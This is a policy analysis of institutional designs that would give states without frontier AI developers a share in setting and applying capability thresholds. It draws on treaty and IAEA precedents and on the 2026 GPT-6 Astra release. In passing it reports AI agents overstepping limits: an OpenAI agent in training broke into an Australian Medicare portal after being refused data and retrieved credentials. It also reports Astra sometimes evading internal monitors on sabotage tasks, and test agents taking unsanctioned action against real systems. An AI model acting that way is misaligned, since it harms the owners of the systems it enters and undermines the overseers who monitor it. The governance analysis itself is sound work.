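# Institutional designs for sharing authority over frontier AI thresholds with states that have no frontier developers

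## What threshold authority is and who holds it now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Examples include GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI began to release in September 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Developers test such systems for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computers or helping someone develop a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a stated level of such an ability at which specified safeguards or restrictions are required. A developer may usually cross a threshold if it adds the safeguards. A red line is a stricter limit that nobody may cross, whatever safeguards they offer.

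A few companies in very few countries now make most of the decisions about where these levels lie and when a system has reached them. A frontier state is one with frontier AI developers in its jurisdiction, at present mainly the United States and China. A non-developer state, whether rich or poor, has none.

Whether a state counts as having a frontier developer depends on how the frontier is defined, so a new definition could move a country from one group to the other without any change in its AI industry. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) used the threshold in a California statute, which is training that takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They counted a jurisdiction as having no frontier developer if, by outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model on that scale by 30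 July 2026. By this test France and Canada have no frontier developer, because their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, fall below the threshold. Kenya and Nigeria have none either. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) prefer to define the frontier by what systems can do rather than by a fixed number, arguing that the frontier keeps moving.

### The four decisions

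Threshold authority is the power to take any of four decisions:

- where a threshold lies (setting it);
- whether a particular system has crossed it (the formal finding is a determination);
- what follows from that finding (deciding the consequences);
- when the threshold itself changes (revising it).

Setting a threshold can leave important decisions to whoever tests models against it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the company's definition of its Critical level of cyberattack capability. A model reaches that level if, with no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. Whoever runs the tests decides how many systems count as "many" and how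 hardened they must be. A state that helped write the definition but had no part in the testing would have little say in whether a model is judged to have reached the level.

### Who takes them today

Developers hold more threshold authority than anyone else. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines the Critical level and a lower one called High. The company wrote these levels, decides whether a model has reached them, judges whether its own safeguards suffice, and can rewrite the framework.

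The US government has begun to set its own threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of models. It also told these officials to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers take part by choice, and the order creates no licensing power, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stressed. In August the standards were still secret, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Other governments therefore cannot learn the American threshold from any public text, let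 alone contest it.

Washington can also decide consequences by command, and it did so ten days after the order. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no specifics of the security concern, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that Anthropic then disabled the models for all its customers, Americans included, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after eighteen days in which one frontier state had decided whether customers everywhere could use the models. It had also asked OpenAI to confine GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's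 advanced AI models*.

In the United States, California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models, though a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's statute, Senate Bill 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to determine which models it covers, but an operation count cannot show how dangerous a model is.

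The European Union comes closest to real authority among non-developer states. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, including foreign companies. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out that a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there if it places such a model on the European market. CEPS also wants the EU's AI Office to test models' offensive cyber capabilities itself rather than rely on developers' claims.

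Until this summer, the Office could hardly have done so. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* described regulators as dependent on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered the European Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the cyber risks of Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson responded that the AI Office would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

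Outside the EU there is much less threshold authority. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the relevant provisions in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that 22 per cent are in binding law. Of the twenty, only the EU places a binding duty to evaluate on model developers. The prohibitions they found address how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do. This matters because a capability threshold is a rule about what a system can do, and a government that bans only misuse cannot act until misuse occurs.

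Several states have instead built institutes that test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest case. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic let test Mythos in April 2026, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's role as evaluating models and identifying risks before they reach the public. Its work informs a decision that someone else makes. Schwab and colleagues found that the founders of almost every evaluation body in their sample likewise gave it no power to act on its results.

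No international body can make any of the four decisions with binding force. The United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses evidence for governments but makes no decisions for them. The panel's first report came out in July 2026. It works on a yearly cycle, and its next report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

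### Twenty-seven days in the summer of 2026

The release of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public record of all this at work, since OpenAI announced each step.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's step | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | States that it cannot rule out the Critical level | 0 |
| 18 August | States that Astra may meet the level | 11 |
| 1 September | Determines that Astra meets it, and judges its safeguards sufficient | 25 |
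| 3 September | Begins release | 27 |

OpenAI had reached the first conclusion the night before it published, after a few days of internal tests. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. Its mid-August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), still described the evidence as preliminary.

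OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the grounds for the determination. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an assessment directed by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine, and it went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

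The same document contains the decision on consequences. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59 per cent for the previous model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on how much risk is tolerable and for whom, which better measurement would not settle. A government whose hospitals run on old software might judge this differently from OpenAI.

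OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Selected organisations got it first, and paying users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

In its August warning, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" but named none, which leaves open whether any foreign state had a formal role. The US government had an informal one. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The administration then reviewed the model before release under its voluntary framework, which can give officials up to 30 days of access, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as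 AI advances* (2026).

The UK institute tested Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA was testing the model about a week after its release, and that it was unclear what would follow if the agency found a serious problem. The EU is a harder case than other foreign governments because OpenAI owes it legal duties for any model it sells there. But nothing on the public record shows the Commission, or any foreign government, approving, delaying or attaching conditions to the release. On that record, foreign states tested Astra but had no formal part in deciding whether to release it.

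Twenty-seven days is a single case, and probably a generous one, because OpenAI slowed itself down and chose to publish a warning before it was sure. A state that learned of it only at the determination would have had two days. Release also comes late. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company's framework required safeguards even for internal use, because a model this capable could do harm from inside the company that built it. OpenAI had already restarted a large training run for Astra's successors on 28 August, four days before the determination.

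### Why other states claim a share

The claim rests first on harm that crosses borders. If Astra can break into a browser in California, it can break into the same browser in Jakarta. So far this argument relies more on how harm could spread than on recorded damage. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an ENISA count of 11,079 cyber incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322, or about 3 per cent, affected several EU member states at once. That count covers cyberattacks in general, with or without AI. The evaluation incidents of July 2026 are more relevant. According to Schwab and colleagues, AISI recorded nineteen cases across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Restrictions also have effects across borders, as they did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

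Computing power is also concentrated, which leaves most states no other route to authority over thresholds. The UN panel's report, as quoted by The Indian Express, puts 75 per cent of it in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent in the rest of the world. These figures cover the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, public and private, in 2025, though they are often repeated as shares of all AI computing. They exclude secret and smaller clusters. They also assign clusters by location, so one that an American firm runs in Norway would count for Norway, and the 10 per cent may overstate what other countries control. According to the same report, 59 notable models came from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else.

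Concentration matters because a non-developer state can neither license nor tax the companies whose models it must live with, as Schwab and colleagues observe, but it does not by itself entitle anybody to a vote. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose critique they discuss, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He thinks such states have little hope of constraining frontier developers and should focus on how AI is used at home. That is sensible advice for a ministry with a small budget, but it does not address what happened on the two days in September.

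*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined participation in seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration of the 2023 Bletchley summit. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of them, while seven countries had joined all of them. The count is two years old and predates the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. It is also limited evidence of who holds power, because none of the seven initiatives gave its members a decision over any threshold.

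The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a more telling case, because the absent states missed the drafting of a treaty. Schwab and colleagues report that five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated it were Latin American and the rest were high-income OECD members. None was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final.

### Five tests

Institutions in other fields have given outsiders a share in similar decisions through many mechanisms, from notice periods to vetoes. Five questions help judge whether a mechanism would do the same for AI thresholds.

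1. Does it change outcomes? The evidence to look for is a case in which a decision came out differently because a weaker state used the device. Attendance and speeches do not count.

2. Does it fit the 27-day clock? A device that starts with the determination has two days. One that is far too slow for determinations may still serve for setting and revising thresholds, which can take months.

3. Does it survive information hazards? An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information enables harm. To check OpenAI's finding properly, a foreign expert would want to see the browser attack itself, and on 1 September the company was still reporting two of the flaws Astra had found to the people who could fix them. Some devices only work if every member can see the evidence.

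4. Can poorly resourced states use it? Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked at the readiness of 24 countries in their 2026 report. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for controlling how AI systems are deployed. A right to object within ten days is worth little to a ministry where nobody can read an evaluation.

5. Will frontier states stay in? The US government rejects global regulation of AI, and nine tenths of the computing power in the UN panel's figure is in the United States and China. If they walk out, the device governs nothing at the frontier. Yet a device that changes outcomes will sometimes stop a frontier state from doing what it wanted, so it can pass this test simply by failing the test of outcomes.

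## Duties to notify and consult other states before a threshold is crossed

The smallest role a state can have in a threshold decision is to hear about it early enough to react. The value of this notice depends on which event triggers the duty to notify, which states must be notified, what the notice must contain, how long the notifier must then wait, and whether it must answer comments. Treaties in other fields differ widely on these points and create four distinct duties.

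- Notice of an accident follows an event that has already happened. The notifier does not wait for a reply, since the purpose is to let others protect themselves.
- Prior notice of a plan comes while the notifier can still change its mind.
- Consultation obliges the notifier to hear comments and take them into account, but it still makes the decision itself.
- Prior consent lets the recipient refuse.

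A duty to report only accidents would not have covered OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026, because the company was reporting a dangerous ability, not an accident.

### Notice after an accident

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident on 28 April, after staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States and China have joined.

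The duty to notify applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in a way "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government responsible, whether the plant is private or state-run, must then notify "forthwith" every state that the release may reach, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It first reports the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, the location. It then provides information on the likely cause, the make-up of the release, the weather and any protective measures, with updates as the situation develops. It must also answer requests for more information promptly, as far as it reasonably can. Each party must keep a contact point available around the clock.

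The duty to notify depends heavily on the notifying state's honesty, because that state judges for itself whether a radioactive release is significant. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Researchers traced the probable source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident there had caused it, and no government submitted a notification.

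No comparable treaty covers AI accidents. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching public medical spending during an internal training exercise. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, refused it some of the data, the agent broke in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

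Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. At least 29 days had passed since OpenAI found it, which was longer than the time between first warning and release for Astra. When Astra's release began on 3 September, the Australian government still did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its portals.

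The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. Nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not ask the company for details until 22 September, according to Guardian reporting collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

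OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish investigating before it gave agencies a detailed account, but its September email was still wrong. In the email, the company reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. Nineteen days later, it wrote that the agent had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

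The nuclear convention's rules would have fixed some of these problems. The requirement to notify "forthwith" would have meant a message in mid-August, with corrections later, and a contact point staffed around the clock could have saved most of the nine days. The rules would not have shortened the 55 days between the breach and the date by which OpenAI had it on record. The trigger for notification would also need rewriting. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", so a duty that applied only to significant harm might not have covered the incident. Unauthorised entry into another country's systems would be a better trigger, whatever the damage.

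### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China, the two main frontier states, have agreed to set up a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, but only between themselves. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). Within a week, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

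In November Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly what counts as one, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA (2026), and the two governments still communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

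President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported, but Daily Sabah's *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand* said the account contained no timetable or specific commitments. The main AI news Bessent gave from the trip was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, did not mention the incident channel. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the two leaders were days away from another meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed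 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had said they would meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government appeared to have announced by then that the channel was working.

The US-China channel excludes third countries, so Australia would have received no notice through it even if it had been running in June. Its purpose also differs from what Australia needed. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, worries that an AI agent could break into Chinese or American infrastructure and be mistaken for a deliberate attack by the other government. A channel built to prevent that can serve its purpose even if no one uses it to warn a third country that an agent is inside its hospital network.

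George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". They may, but Trump has portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players in the field, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Australia and eight other partners joined an American declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which commits them to work together against theft and smuggling of the technology. As VOA describes it, the declaration does not cover warnings about models.

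### Notice and consultation before a decision

The 1991 Espoo Convention covers projects such as power stations, dams and pipelines whose environmental effects may cross a border. Its procedure starts before anyone approves the project.

1. The state where the project would stand notifies any state that is likely to suffer significant harm, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public.
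2. The notice describes the project, what is known of its cross-border effects and the kind of decision under way, and it sets a reasonable time for a reply.
3. If the other state wants to take part, it receives the environmental assessment, and its authorities and public can comment.
4. The two governments consult on ways to reduce the harm, which can include alternatives and the option of not building.
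5. The first state decides. It must take "due account" of the comments and the consultation, and it must send the other state its decision with reasons.

The Espoo Convention requires a government to explain its decision to affected states but not to reach agreement with them. It sets nearly all its deadlines only as "reasonable". One exception is that a state that believes it should have been notified, and was not, can demand an inquiry commission, which has two months to give an opinion and may take two more. The first such inquiry, into a canal Ukraine was building in the Danube delta, reported in July 2006, nearly two years after Romania had asked for it.

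In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (20 April 2010), the International Court of Justice had to decide what follows when a government skips such steps. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on its side of the river that separates it from Argentina. Under a 1975 treaty, either country had to inform a joint river commission of such plans. The commission then had 30 days to judge whether the project might seriously damage the other country. If it might, that country had 180 days to study the plans and object, and an objection opened a further 180 days of negotiation. If the talks failed, the dispute could go to the Court.

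Uruguay issued the first environmental authorisations for both mills before it informed the commission, and it allowed construction while negotiations continued. The Court found, by 13 votes to 1, that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties. It held that the duty to inform began as soon as the plans were developed enough for a preliminary assessment, even if a full one did not yet exist. OpenAI was in a similar position on 7 August, when it could not rule out the Critical level but had not finished testing. The Court also refused to count information that the companies had given the commission, because the treaty placed the duty on the government. On that reasoning, OpenAI's public statements could not have discharged a duty that rested on the United States.

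Argentina won little beyond the finding that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties. The Court held, by 11 votes to 3, that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river. It refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the only mill that had been built, which had been running since November 2007. It also awarded no compensation, holding that a declaration of the procedural breach was sufficient satisfaction. The Court held that the ban on building applied only during the negotiating period, so Uruguay was free to build after that period ended, even while the judges considered the case.

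In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental effects of a road along its border with Nicaragua before building it, but as in *Pulp Mills*, it gave the complaining state only a declaration. The judgment also extended the duty to notify and consult. A state whose assessment confirms a risk of significant cross-border harm must notify and consult the other state, where that is necessary to work out preventive measures, even if no treaty between them requires it. Both cases concerned physical works on or beside a shared river, and applying the rule to an AI model would be a considerable further step.

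### Prior consent

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, lets a country refuse imports of living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Its main procedure, advance informed agreement, applies before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the importer's environment. The exporting side must notify the importer's national authority in writing and include a description of the organism, its intended use and a risk assessment.

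The importer has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. Within 270 days of receiving it, the importer must approve the shipment, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the period. Days spent waiting for this information do not count toward the 270. If the importer misses a deadline, the exporter may not treat its silence as consent.

Some of this would help a country with few AI experts. The importer can make the notifier pay for the risk assessment, and it can refuse even if the science is uncertain. A rule that silence is not consent also protects a ministry that is slow because it has three staff. (It protects one that is slow on purpose just as well.)

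The Cartagena Protocol's consent rule is hard to apply to AI because it covers only a country's own imports. A government that refuses a modified seed can keep it out of its fields if its customs controls work. A government could likewise refuse to let OpenAI sell Astra to its residents, and companies can already block customers by country. But someone elsewhere could still use Astra to attack that country's hospitals. To prevent this, the government would need a right to refuse release anywhere in the world, which Cartagena's negotiators never had to grant. If every non-developer state had that right, any one of them could block a model for everyone.

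### Fitting the deadlines into 27 days

Starting each procedure on the day of OpenAI's warning about Astra, 27 days before the release, gives the following dates.

| Procedure | Periods it allows | If it had begun on 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | Notice "forthwith", no waiting period | Notice at once, no effect on the release date |
| Espoo Convention | "Reasonable" times; 2 to 4 months for an inquiry | No fixed end; an inquiry would report between 7 October and 7 December 2026 |
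| River Uruguay treaty | 30 + 180 + 180 = 390 days | 1 September 2027 |
| Cartagena Protocol | 90 days to acknowledge, 270 to decide | Acknowledgement by 5 November 2026, decision by 4 May 2027 |

The Cartagena Protocol's 270-day period is ten times as long as the Astra interval, and even the river commission's 30-day preliminary review would have ended after the release. Such periods could still suit a decision to set or revise a threshold, which need not wait on any one model. They are too long for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a faster procedure has to start earlier and require less.

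It could start when a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. The developer would tell its own government, which would pass the notice on to every participating state. Espoo's test of who is likely to suffer harm works for a river, but it cannot pick out the countries that a cyberattack might reach. The rest of the timetable might look like this:

| Day | Date in Astra's case | Step |
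|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 August | Home government sends the notice to contact points staffed around the clock |
| 1 | 8 August | Recipients acknowledge it |
| 10 | 17 August | Recipients send comments, alone or jointly |
| 17 | 24 August | Home government and developer answer in writing |
| 25 | 1 September | Developer publishes its determination and reasons, and explains what it did about the comments |
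| 30 | 6 September | Earliest release |

The notice could fit on two pages. It would state the threshold, the kind of ability involved, the tests already done and those still to come. It would also give the earliest dates for release and for wider use inside the company, the planned safeguards and the date of the next update. The most useful part for recipients would be a list of steps they could take at home in the meantime, such as patching certain kinds of systems first. The notice would leave out anything that would work as instructions for an attack.

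Developers would have to wait at least 21 days after the notice and at least five days after the reasons are given before releasing a model. These waiting periods would have moved Astra's release from 3 to 6 September. If OpenAI had not given notice until its determination on 1 September, the earliest release date would have been 22 September, 16 days later. This gives developers a reason to send notices early, but it may also tempt them to send one for every new model, and officials who receive a warning every fortnight will stop reading them.

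A rule tied to release would not have helped Australia in June, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was running inside OpenAI's own training. Accidents need a separate duty to notify, with no waiting period and a deadline measured in hours from discovery.

### Whether consultation without a veto is empty

Critics who think a duty to consult achieves little can cite *Pulp Mills*. Argentina had a treaty, a joint commission and a judgment in its favour, but the mill stayed. A developer that knows it will make the final decision can treat foreign comments as a formality. The states that commented may even be worse off, because the developer can then say it consulted them.

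Defenders of consultation reply that having to wait, give reasons and leave a public record constrains a decision-maker even if it makes the final decision. Of these, the duty to wait has the firmest legal basis. Uruguay was obliged not to build during the negotiating period, and if it had followed the treaty, Argentina could have had more than a year to press for changes. Five days give a foreign government hardly any leverage over OpenAI, but they do give the country's hospitals time to install updates, which helps even a state with no influence on the decision.

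OpenAI already publishes reasons for its decisions, but a duty to answer comments would also make it address questions it did not choose. For example, OpenAI's own figures show that roughly one in twelve attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help succeeded. Under such a duty, a foreign government could have asked what happens when an attacker tries fifty times, and OpenAI would have had to reply in writing before release. The reply might change nothing, but it would be on record if an attack occurred.

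The Medicare case is some evidence that a record can change behaviour. Australia had no treaty to invoke, but once the dates were public, OpenAI apologised, promised to notify affected parties immediately and told the parliamentary inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Australia is a rich country, though, and its government could take its "extreme concern" directly to OpenAI's chief executive, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. A poorer state might have received a weaker response. OpenAI also mainly promised to change how it reports and monitors incidents. Nothing suggests that Australia's complaints altered a decision about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it.

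The objection is right about bare consultation, so skipping it should carry a penalty. European Union law imposes one for technical rules, such as product standards. Member states must notify the European Commission of drafts and normally wait three months before adopting them. In *CIA Security* (1996), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national courts must not enforce a rule against private parties if the government had failed to notify it. No world court could impose a similar penalty on an AI release, but a jurisdiction with a large market, such as the EU, could make proof of notice a condition of sale.

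It is unclear whether Washington would accept any of these duties. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but his own Treasury Secretary proposed the alert mechanism with China. The American treaty record is also mixed. The United States joined the nuclear notification convention, signed Espoo but never ratified it, and stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol. China joined the nuclear convention and Cartagena but is not a party to Espoo. Given these records, a treaty on accident notices for AI looks achievable, but a duty to consult before release would be much harder to get accepted, even one that would have delayed OpenAI by only three days.

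## Reserved seats on the bodies that set thresholds

Unlike a duty to consult, a seat on the deciding body lets a state take part in the decision. The seat's value depends on whether it belongs to a government or to an individual.

A government with a state seat chooses its delegate, sends instructions and can recall the delegate at any time. The delegate can trade support on one question for support on another, and can commit the government to the result. An expert seat belongs to an individual who serves in a personal capacity. Governments may nominate candidates, but the expert should not take instructions from any government. A Kenyan scientist in an expert seat may know what a cyberattack would do to hospitals in Nairobi, but she cannot vote on Kenya's behalf and is free to conclude that the Kenyan government is wrong.

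### How the IAEA fills its Board

States have held the seats on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1957. The Board makes formal findings about particular countries, much as an AI body would about particular systems. On 12 June 2025, it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its inspection obligations.

The Board has 35 members, drawn from the 182 states that allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) counts in the agency. Article VI of the IAEA statute provides three ways onto it:

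- The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing raw materials such as uranium.
- It also designates the most advanced member in each of eight regions that has no state among the ten.
- The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects 22 more. Twenty of these seats have fixed regional quotas, and the other two are open to several regions.

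Designated members serve for one year, and the Board can designate them again without limit. Elected members serve for two years, and those in the quota seats cannot stand again immediately.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members for 2025–26. Eleven were newly elected (IAEA, 2025) and eleven were elected the year before (IAEA, 2024), which leaves thirteen designated members.

| Region | Designated members, 2025–26 | Elected seats |
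|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | 0 |
| Latin America | Brazil | 5 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
| Far East | China, Japan | 1 |
| Open to several regions | None | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 22 |

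The formula gives the technically advanced states near-permanent membership. The thirteen designated members also hold just over a third of the Board's seats, so if they act together they can block a budget, which needs two thirds of the votes.

The elected members hold 22 of the 35 votes, and most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting. Russia and China, both designated members, opposed the Iran finding, so at most 11 of the 13 designated members could have supported it. At least eight of the 19 votes in favour therefore came from elected members.

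Those votes show that weaker states took part, but an earlier dispute comes closer to showing that they changed an outcome. In June 2009 developing countries on the Board held up plans for an international reserve of reactor fuel because they feared it would erode their right to produce their own. When the Board approved a reserve in December 2010, its resolution expressly preserved that right.

The IAEA's statute includes regional quotas partly because an unwritten promise failed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, recounts South Africa's claim that the drafters had privately agreed to give Africa and the Middle East one of the three seats not assigned to a region. In 1957 the General Conference elected Guatemala, Peru and Turkey to those seats over Morocco. In 1961 it approved an amendment guaranteeing the area more seats, but at the same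 session it again failed to elect an African candidate. Ghana and Tunisia then attended as non-voting observers. Congo and Morocco won seats only after the amendment took effect in 1963.

### The enlargement of 1999

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency last grew when China joined the agency in 1984. The Board's members agreed without discussion to recommend another designated seat, and China took it that year, although the amendment creating it did not enter into force until 1990. States from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had already been asking for more elected seats for seven years, and they waited another fifteen years for an amendment.

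On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved a Board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. The designated members' share of seats would rise from 37 to 42 per cent, so the enlargement would not disadvantage the states that the Board designates. The enlargement is still not in force because it must first meet two conditions.

Two thirds of the agency's members must accept it. Mayhew found that 68 had done so by 2025, when 120 were required. The number required rises as states join the agency, and was 96 in 2007. Eight states accepted between 2017 and 2025. At that pace, the remaining 52 acceptances would take about 50 years, even if no other state joined.

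The Board and the General Conference must also each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that assigns every member state to a region, but they have never adopted one. Israel is particularly hard to place because Arab states declared in 1998 that they would not accept it in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace.

Because no list assigns states to regional groups, each group decides whom to admit, and a state that no group admits cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan was in that position for some thirty years. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat, and the group then admitted it as part of a deal. Twelve members still belong to no group.

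An AI body could avoid much of this by assigning every state to a region in its founding text. It should also not require two thirds of a growing membership to ratify later enlargement.

### Expert seats on the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The selection must weigh expertise against regional and gender balance, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The current co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

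The nationality limit is probably the rule that most helps non-developer states. The United States and China dominate computing power, but together they can have at most four nationals among the 40 members.

The Assembly approved the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, but two Americans sit on it. A government cannot vacate an expert's seat by withdrawing, but it also has no obligation to accept the conclusions of an expert who does not represent it.

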